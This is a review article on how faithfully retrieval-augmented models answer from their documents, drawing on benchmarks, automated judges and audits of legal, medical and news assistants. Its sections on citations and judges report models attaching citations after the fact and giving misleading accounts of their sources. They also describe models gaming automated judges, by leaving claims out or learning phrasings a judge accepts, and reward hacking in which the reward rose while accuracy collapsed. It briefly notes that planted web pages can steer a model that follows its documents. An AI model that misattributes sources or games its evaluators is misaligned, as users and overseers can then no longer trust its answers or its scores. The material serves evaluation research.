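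Paired training raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of fully correct pairs from 30% to 61% on questions that need several facts and from 40% to 75% on SQuAD. The share also rose from 45% to 76% on the true ConFiQA passages, a source the model had not trained on. Unrelated abilities mostly changed little. Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly on mathematics, while Qwen3-4B lost about four points on a test of general knowledge.

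### When a search doesn't find enough

An ordinary search often returns relevant pages that lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a set of documents as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. The *Seinfeld* cast page is relevant but insufficient. A page that falsely names ABC is sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true. If one page names ABC and another names NBC, and nothing shows which is right, the two together are insufficient.

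People labelled 115 questions and their documents by this definition, and 63 had sufficient documents. The models in the table date from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
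| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

When the documents did not contain enough information, Gemini answered half of the questions, and four in five of those answers were wrong. Each figure for insufficient documents is based on 52 questions, so the margin of error is up to 14 points either way.

Joren and colleagues count a right answer from insufficient documents as a success, whereas PFaithBench counts it as a failure. On three larger sets of questions, where a language model judged whether the documents were sufficient, leading models got 35% to 62% of questions right despite insufficient documents. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the documents supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training. A product that declined to answer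 whenever the documents were insufficient would give none of these right answers, which is a loss if its users need the truth but not if they need a source they can check.

Models also decline to answer less often once they have documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions fell from 100% to 18.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, though GPT-4o's barely changed. Some of this fall is desirable, since the documents often contain the answer, though Joren and colleagues call it paradoxical. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) summarize the same research in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* and give a more alarming comparison, in which Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure appears to cover only the questions for which the search didn't find enough information. Those questions may be harder, so the documents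 may not account for the whole increase.

Joren and colleagues tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 2,000 examples, including 400 with insufficient documents for which they changed the answer to "I don't know". On HotpotQA, however, abstentions fell from 9.2% to 2% and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The training data probably explains much of this. Only about 44% of the examples had sufficient documents, and about 700 of the roughly 1,100 others kept their original answers, so most of the insufficient examples trained the model to answer anyway. The researchers also kept whichever version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favours models that rarely decline to answer.

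They had more success leaving the model alone and deciding separately when to show its answer. A simple classifier combined the model's stated confidence with a judgement of whether the documents were sufficient. At the same number of answered questions, this raised accuracy by up to about 10 points over confidence alone, though for Gemma on one set it added nothing. (The prompt printed for the smaller judge model swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone who reuses it should correct that first.)

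### When the document is false

Some ConFiQA passages contain invented facts that contradict what a model learned in training. PFaithBench marks the false answer in these passages as correct, because the prompt restricts the model to the passage. Even so, no model gave that answer more than 54% of the time, while most of the larger models scored 80% to 90% on the true versions.

Paired training changed this, although none of the training passages came from ConFiQA. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer.

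| Model | True passage: before | True passage: after | False passage: before | False passage: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 85.8% | 29.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 85.7% | 18.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.6% | 81.3% | 36.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76.6% | 79.4% | 40.2% | 41.7% |

All four models repeated the false passage's answer more often after training. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case, because its score on true passages hardly changed. It gave some other answer for 52% of the false passages before training and 34% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of those other answers were true, but many probably came from memory. Llama-3.2-3B improved by 28 points on both true and false passages, so it may just have become better at finding answers. The changes in the Qwen models are small.

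A developer who trains a model to stay within its documents should therefore expect it to repeat more of their errors.

The case for making a model follow its documents strictly is strongest when the operator controls them. If a company changes its refund policy, what the model learned about the old policy becomes a source of errors, and the new policy will conflict with it just as a false document would. An operator can also audit a fixed collection, so when an answer is wrong, someone can find the page it came from, correct it, and expect every later answer to change. This is impossible if the model answers from memory whenever its documents conflict with what it learned, because nobody can inspect that memory in the same way.

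The argument weakens when the documents come from the open web, because anyone who can get a page into the search results can control the answers of a model that follows its documents. Misleading answers can also occur without an attacker. GopherCite repeated Red Bull's slogan about wings because it was required to support its answer with a quote.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the source. Suppose a document is right with probability *d* and the model's memory with probability *m*, independently of each other. If they disagree and exactly one is right, the chance that it is the document is

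d(1 − m) / (d(1 − m) + m(1 − d))

If the model's memory is right 95% of the time, a curated collection that is right 99% of the time is correct in 84% of these disagreements, while web pages that are right 90% of the time are correct in only 32%. A planted page violates the assumption of independence because its author can choose exactly the questions on which the model will be fooled.

A model could also report both, for example by answering "This page names ABC, but I recall NBC" and citing the page. The user would learn what the document contains and that there is reason to doubt it. None of the rewards described so far would train a model to do this. PFaithBench's judge sorts each reply into right, wrong or declined, with no category for an answer with an objection. Fetching more documents may also help, because a second page that names NBC would contradict the first, and a model that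 has learned to decline when evidence is insufficient should then decline.

### Citations attached after the fact

Auditing the documents controls the answers only if the model uses them. Suppose a model has both *Seinfeld* pages, answers "NBC" and cites the history page. The page supports the claim, so the citation would pass an entailment check. But the model may have drawn the answer from its training and found a matching page afterwards. If the operator later corrected an error on that page, the answer might not change.

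Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was in the input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and its input includes one document that says so and another about Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document is wrong. If the model cites the other document, the citation is correct, but the output doesn't show whether the model took the answer from it or had already learned it in training.

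Some training methods use citations of this kind. In AGREE's training examples, for instance, an entailment model added the citations after the answer was complete. Such examples teach a model to cite a passage that supports its claim, which lets a reader check the claim, but not necessarily the passage the claim came from.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They first collected its cited answers to questions from Natural Questions. Then they took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again. A bare phrase gives no information, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it.

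| Where the phrase went | Cases in which the model cited that document |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract overstates this result by presenting it as post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. The experiment measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, which could be much higher than the share of ordinary citations that the model attached after the fact. The percentages also exclude the 30% to 37% of runs in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

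Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control the original lacked. They required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four words from the model's own answer. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

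| Questions | Source of passages | Citations that moved to the planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

This is about one citation in eight across the three Wikipedia sets (the paper's figure is roughly one in seven). The planted words clearly caused the change. Without them, the input is the same as in the first run, and the model always picked its most likely token, so it would give the same answer with the same citation.

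The control matters more when the words go into a document that the model already cites for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cites that document for any sentence 79% to 90% of the time. Without them the rate is 100%, because the researchers chose documents that the model had cited, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. Counting only citations for the planted claim gives 11% to 20%.

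The two studies found fairly similar rates for random documents, 12% for Command R+ and 11% for Qwen on Natural Questions. For relevant but uncited documents, the rates were 57% and 14%. The citation format may explain part of this gap. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it only had to add the planted one, while Qwen had to drop its original citation. The models and the rules for counting cases also differ.

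Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that some of the moved citations may be legitimate. If someone adds "NBC first aired *Seinfeld*" to the cast page, that page now supports the claim, so a model that cites it is following its instructions, even if the sentence looks out of place there. This doesn't explain citing a cartoon summary for an unfinished phrase about Heath Ledger, but Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many cases were of each kind.

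They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. The only significant difference from the original model was a rise of three points for one agent on RAGTruth. The trial would probably have detected any change of seven points or more. The agents worked from five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, so they might behave differently in normal use. However, their rewards did not depend on which passage they cited, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

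Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their test to the reward, so that a model loses points whenever its citation follows the planted words. They haven't tried this, and a model might find a shortcut. For instance, it could learn to ignore the ends of passages, where the planted words always appear. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) saw a similar failure when they rewarded a small model for mathematical solutions that the model itself judged correct. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse. This remedy is harder to apply to citations, because nobody has a reference answer for which passage a model really used.

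## Benchmarks and the automated judges of evidence support

The judge of whether a model's answers are "supported" is nearly always another model, because people are too slow and expensive to check every sentence against its documents. These automated judges make many mistakes. FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's benchmark for answering from documents, uses two judges. In a check against human labels, one accepted 32% of the unsupported responses and the other 51%. Scores from such a benchmark can help compare models, but they are weak evidence of whether any single answer is supported.

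### How a judge scores an answer

A judge splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with the documents, and combines the verdicts into a score. Many systems, including AGREE, treat each sentence as one claim. The judge can be an entailment model or a general language model given instructions. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints one such set of instructions in full. Under these instructions, the judge must label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of support (for example, "Enjoy your fruit!"). For each supported sentence, it must also copy out the passage that supports it.

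Suppose a model has the two *Seinfeld* pages. The history page states that NBC broadcast the pilot, and the cast page states that Jason Alexander played George. The model writes three claims:

| Claim | Pages cited | Pages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| NBC first aired *Seinfeld*. | History, cast | History |
| Jason Alexander played George. | Cast | Cast |
| The show ran for nine seasons. | History | None |

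citation recall = supported claims / all claims = 2/3 = 0.67

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations = 2/4 = 0.5

The unsupported claim lowers both scores, while the unnecessary citation of the cast page lowers only precision. *Seinfeld* did run for nine seasons, but neither page mentions this. Because the judge measures faithfulness rather than factuality, it should still reject the claim.

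FACTS Grounding combines the verdicts more strictly and fails a response if even one claim lacks support, so this answer would score 0. Deleting the third sentence would make the answer pass and raise its recall to 1 and its precision to 0.67, so a model can improve its score on all of these measures by leaving sentences out.

The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer with ten claims will pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

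### The FACTS Grounding test

Jacovi and colleagues hired people to write 1,719 prompts and kept half of them private. Each prompt contains a web document, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. In one, the document describes robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how the robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners. The documents average 2,500 tokens, run up to 32,000, and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. The writers avoided requests that require expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

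An eligibility rule counts evasive answers as failures. When a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a model could reply that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The document supports this reply, but the reply leaves out nearly everything the user wanted. In the first version of the benchmark, a response was ineligible only if all three judges agreed. The rule lowered scores by 1 to 5 points.

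It probably misses most evasive answers. On 450 labelled responses, the three judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible ones. Because the verdict had to be unanimous, together they could have caught at most 19%. (The published results don't state which class these miss rates describe, but on the opposite reading each judge would have rejected most of the good answers.)

The benchmark doesn't test abstention, because every document contains what the user asks for. It therefore doesn't penalize a model that never declines to answer, though such a model would do badly on PFaithBench.

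In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but replaced the three original judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A model's score is the average of the pass rates from the judges. The table shows some of the results from December 2025.

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
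| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor, although it led the wider FACTS suite, which also tests memory, web search and questions about images.

Scores for models released in 2026 are harder to find. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that on 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the whole suite with an average of 67.7. Doroshenko gives Gemini's scores on two of the four tests and the top score on each of the other two, so its grounding score must be between about 59 and 76.

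### How often judges agree with people

Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels on 320 responses. People had marked about 79% of these as supported. The published precision and recall of the two chosen judges imply these error rates:

| Judge | Supported responses rejected | Unsupported responses accepted | Rejections that matched the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 51% | 44% |
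| GPT-5 | 27% | 32% | 40% |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 judged a response unsupported, people had usually labeled it supported. A judge that accepted every response would have matched the human labels 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported responses. Both models scored about 65 on this measure, while a judge that accepted every response would score 44.

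If these error rates applied to every model, a model whose responses were all supported would score about 78, and one whose responses were all unsupported would score about 42. GPT-5.2's 76.2 would then be close to the maximum, but o3's 36.2 would be below the minimum. The eligibility rule may explain part of that, and the judges' error rates probably also vary with the model being judged. So nobody can convert a FACTS score into the true share of supported responses.

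A judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. In a similar check for the first version, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions, and GPT-4o accepted 98% of the unsupported responses with one set and 18% with another. The three judges accepted 73% to 95% of the unsupported responses when they gave a single verdict on the whole response, but only 32% to 56% when they labelled each sentence first. Splitting an answer into claims helps a judge find errors, but it can also make the judge too strict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly rejected 35% of supported responses when it labelled sentences and 7% when it gave a single verdict.

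Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models also rate their own responses higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. This bias is small compared with the differences in strictness between judges. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o accepted 50% of the same responses.

Self-preference is more of a concern in the second version, which has no judge from a third company. The two judges came second and third in the test they judged, and models from Google and OpenAI took the top four places. But OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 did badly with the same judges, so the ranking doesn't prove favouritism. Human labels for a sample of each model's responses would show whether the judges are fair.

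### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Since 2023, the AI company Vectara has ranked models by how often their summaries of articles contain hallucinations, which it defines as statements the article does not support. Vectara gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarise and grades the summaries with HHEM, its own hallucination detector. HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that Vectara has tested more than 160 models.

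Vectara later replaced the articles because the best models had become hard to tell apart. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, a summary of the company's announcement, the collection grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, with longer and more complex texts in fields such as law, medicine and finance. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gives their length as 50 to 24,000 words. A model's rates on the old and new articles can't be compared, because a higher rate on the new ones may be due to their difficulty.

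Outsiders can't fully check the results either, because the articles are private and the public version of HHEM may perform differently from the one Vectara uses. The leaderboard does report how often each model answers and how long its summaries are, so readers can spot a model that keeps its hallucination rate low by refusing difficult articles or writing very little.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara's project, responds to the limits of existing detectors by introducing another judge, FaithJudge. This language model reads several human-labelled summaries of an article before it judges a new summary of the same article. The poster reports much higher agreement with human labels than specialised detectors achieved. But the method needs human labels for every article, so a product couldn't use it to check answers about unlabelled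 documents.

### RAGTruth and the limits of human labels

*RAGTruth* (Niu et al., 2024) provides human labels on a larger scale, covering nearly 18,000 responses from models that answered questions, summarised news or turned structured data into prose. Annotators judged each response as a whole and marked the exact words that counted as hallucinations. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small model on these labels, and it was competitive with prompted judges such as GPT-4.

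The responses in RAGTruth come from older models. *LUMINA* (2025) lists them as three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers still use the collection, for instance in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A good score on RAGTruth is evidence that a detector can find the mistakes those models made, but newer models may make different mistakes, perhaps ones that are harder to spot.

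Human labels contain errors too, and some cases have no clear answer. A summary might add that Paris is in France when the article mentions only Paris. The article doesn't strictly support this, but few readers would object. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces another human-labelled collection, TRIVIA+, and includes versions with deliberately faulty labels, which made detection worse. Current detectors also fell well short of the best possible performance, and a basic prompted judge was competitive with specialised methods.

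### Training a judge to ignore wording

A judge may accept a claim in one wording and reject it in another. To prevent this, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, apply the idea behind the paraphrase test to the judge instead of the answering model. They machine-translate each training example into French and back into English, then train a small support checker to give both versions the same verdict. The finished checker reads only the original claim, so this training doesn't slow it down.

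Let ŷ be the checker's estimate of the probability that a document supports a claim, and ŷ_p its estimate for the back-translated version. The correct label, *y*, is 1 or 0. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy CE(y, ŷ), which is large when the checker gives the correct label a low probability. Lin and colleagues add two constraints:

J(ŷ, ŷ_p) ≤ ε₁

CE(y, ŷ_p) ≤ ε₂

J is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far apart the two estimates are:

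J(ŷ, ŷ_p) = ½ × [KL(ŷ ‖ ŷ_p) + KL(ŷ_p ‖ ŷ)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the checker gives "NBC first aired *Seinfeld*" a probability of 0.9 and "*Seinfeld* was broadcast for the first time by NBC" a probability of 0.6, J is 0.27. If the two estimates were equal, J would be 0. A checker could satisfy the first constraint by being wrong about both versions. The second constraint discourages this by requiring the correct verdict on the back-translated version too.

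Training turns the constraints into penalties:

loss = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ × [J(ŷ, ŷ_p) − ε₁] + λ₂ × [CE(y, ŷ_p) − ε₂]

Each step changes the checker's weights to lower the loss. It also changes each λ in proportion to the bracket beside it, without letting λ fall below zero. This method, gradient descent-ascent, should increase the penalty while a constraint is broken and relax it once the constraint holds. But Lin and colleagues set both tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂, to zero. Since neither J nor CE can be negative, the penalties can never shrink. Setting the tolerances to zero also removes any allowance for bad translations, which was one reason for having tolerances.

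Lin and colleagues tested the checker on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, including RAGTruth. They don't name the training data, though they mostly follow the settings of an earlier checker, FactCG. The table gives average F1 for checkers built on two small language models.

| Method | Built on DeBERTa | Built on Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| FactCG | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| With paraphrase constraints | 79.7 | 79.1 |

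The best new checker beats the best earlier one by 1.3 points. The new checkers beat FactCG by 2.6 points when both use DeBERTa and by 0.6 points when both use Flan-T5. Three datasets account for about 95% of the DeBERTa gain, and the average gain on the other eight is only 0.2 points.

The consistency constraint seems to matter more than the extra training examples. With DeBERTa, the first constraint alone reached 78.4, the second alone 77.4, and both together with fixed penalties 77.3. The choice of language also mattered. Translation through Chinese gave 78.9 and through Spanish 78.4, slightly below the best earlier checker.

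Lin and colleagues report no significance test, so a gain of this size could be partly due to chance. They also don't report how often the verdicts changed between wordings, before or after training. The results are therefore modest evidence of better accuracy, but they don't show whether the checker became more consistent.

### What a score reveals about one answer

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own prompts. Suppose an insurer builds an assistant on a model that scored 76 on FACTS Grounding, and a customer asks whether a policy covers flood damage. The chance that the answer is supported may differ from 76%, because the question may require the model to combine several clauses of a long contract, whereas the benchmark's writers avoided complex reasoning. The published margin of error, about two points for most models, covers only the chance variation from testing a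 limited number of prompts, not the judge's mistakes or the effect of moving to another subject.

A judge's performance also varies by subject. The DeBERTa checker with paraphrase constraints had an average F1 of 79.7, but its scores ranged from 61.5 on one dataset to 89.5 on another. OpenHalDet found similar variation in detectors that don't use documents.

The insurer can reasonably infer that a model with a much higher score will probably also do better on similar requests. To estimate its own assistant's error rate, it needs people to check a sample of real answers. If they check 200 and find that 90% are fully supported, the margin of error is about four points either way. The estimate still describes the assistant's answers as a group, and the customer's answer may be among the other 10%.

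### When the same judge trains and tests a model

Using the same judge for training and testing can raise a model's score without making its claims better supported. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 claims have support, and the judge accepts those 80 plus 8 of the 20 unsupported ones, for a score of 88%. Training on the judge's verdicts may teach the model to phrase the other 12 unsupported claims in ways the judge also accepts. The score would then rise to 100%, but still only 80% of the claims would have support.

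AGREE's results carry this risk because it used the same entailment model for training and evaluation. Public benchmarks have a related weakness. FACTS Grounding keeps half of its prompts private so that developers can't train on them, but anyone can use its judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so developers can still train a model to score well with those judges.

A developer can reduce the problem by testing with a judge that was not used in training. This helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes, and two models trained on the same labelled data may share many of them. If people also check a sample of answers from before and after training, the developer can see whether the true rate of support rose along with the judge's score.

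## Deployed products: field audits and what developers report

Commercial products that search for documents and cite them still give many answers that their sources do not support. In a 2024 audit of legal research tools, 17% to 33% of responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. In a 2025 audit of answers to news questions, 31% had significant sourcing problems. Products combine retrieval, prompting and training, so these audits can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

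### Legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three RAG products that American lawyers use to research cases and statutes: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers registered 202 questions before testing, so they could not choose questions they had already seen the tools get wrong. They entered each question into the products and judged the responses by hand. A separate labeller, who had only the written criteria, agreed with the original verdict on 85% of a sample of 48.

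A response counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a true statement. It counts as incomplete if the tool declines to answer or gives no citation for its main claims. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
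| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often across all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to make a mistake. The overall hallucination rates are based on 202 questions and have a margin of error of five to seven percentage points.

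The questions were not a random sample of lawyers' work. They included 70 about law that differs between courts or has changed, and 22 with a false premise. Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, so they don't explain the poor results. Hallucinations were also common on general legal questions, such as those from bar exams.

GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated more often than the legal tools. However, the researchers instructed it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it abstain less often. When the two Thomson Reuters products gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

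*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A citation can fail in each of these ways, as examples from the legal tools show:

| Failure | Example | How a lawyer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited text does not exist | Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules | Look up the rule |
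| The source is real but does not support the claim | Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held | Read the case |
| The source is real and matches the answer, but the answer is wrong | Lexis+ AI gave an old legal test for abortion restrictions and cited a valid case that describes it, although the Supreme Court had overruled that test in 2022 | Find the later ruling |

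The abortion example comes from a trial run, so it isn't in the audit's figures. The hallucination rate combines all these failures, so it doesn't show which is most common. Magesh and colleagues think a misused real case may be more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice the problem.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and then hides any case that Westlaw's database marks as overruled. If so, the filter leaves the bad claim in the answer but removes the citation, which would have been the reader's easiest way to discover the mistake.

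### Medical answers and their sources

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured invented links and unsupported statements separately. They wrote a program called SourceCheckup, which works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page.
2. The model under test answers and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements.
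4. GPT-4 compares every statement with the text of every source, and counts a statement as supported if at least one source backs it up.

The 1,200 questions came in equal numbers from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The models answered in January 2024. The first three columns of figures in the table are calculated from the published rates and divide all of each model's links into three groups.

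| Model | Links that did not work | Working links that supported nothing | Links that supported a statement | Statements supported | Responses fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 1% | 4% | 95% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 30% | 39% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 38% | 40% | 22% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 46% | 35% | 19% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 59% | 28% | 13% | 14% | 8% |

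The models without web search probably invented most of the broken links. The researchers looked up samples of them in the Internet Archive, which stores old web pages, and found an earlier copy for at most 6.5%.

Web search almost eliminated invented links, and nearly all the pages it found were useful. The main remaining problem was that answers included claims their sources did not, and 31% of the statements had no support. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per response but gave fewer than two sources, and more than a fifth of its responses cited nothing, although the prompt asked for sources. About 68% of the responses that did cite something were fully supported.

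These unsupported statements were concentrated in some responses. If each statement had a 69% chance of being supported, independent of the others, only about 10% of six-statement responses would have been fully supported, far below the actual 54%. Close to 80% of responses to questions based on the Mayo Clinic's pages were fully supported, compared with around 30% for questions from Reddit.

GPT-4's judgments of whether a source supported a statement matched the majority view of three doctors for 88% of 284 pairs. The doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 with search had produced and SourceCheckup had marked as unsupported, and they confirmed 105 of those verdicts. This check covered only rejected statements, so it doesn't show how many unsupported ones SourceCheckup accepted. SourceCheckup would also accept a false statement copied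 from an inaccurate web page.

A later version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and 800 questions. GPT-4o with web search did about as well as GPT-4 had. Roughly 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

### News answers

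*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) is a much larger audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, and how well they separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The accuracy problems included invented details and outdated information, according to the EBU (2025).

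| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would fall from 45% to 34%, and the rate of sourcing problems from 31% to 18%. In one response, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France programme to answer whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the quoted information. Sourcing problems also include responses with no sources, so the 31% is not a count of false citations.

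The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which isn't how most people ask about the news. The journalists who judged the answers worked for the same broadcasters, so they knew the material well, but their employers have a stake in how AI companies use it.

Many mistakes were about facts that change over time. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%).

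The BBC had run an earlier round alone. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, though the comparison is imperfect because the second round switched to free versions of the assistants. In January 2026, the Polish research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a replication with similar results, as Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

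Citations protect only the readers who check them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% appears to be a share of all respondents, and only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so the share among those users could be much higher.

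### Elections and public services in 2026

Newer audits find fewer errors on some questions, but the rates vary widely. In October 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, while 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three of these voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one case, Claude told a voter in Michigan that the registration deadlines were later than they really were.

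Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of eight models' answers about the same elections. But Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP, which reported the result, did not give the number of questions or explain how Forum AI scored the answers. The gap between 5% and 40% may therefore reflect different questions or different definitions of an error.

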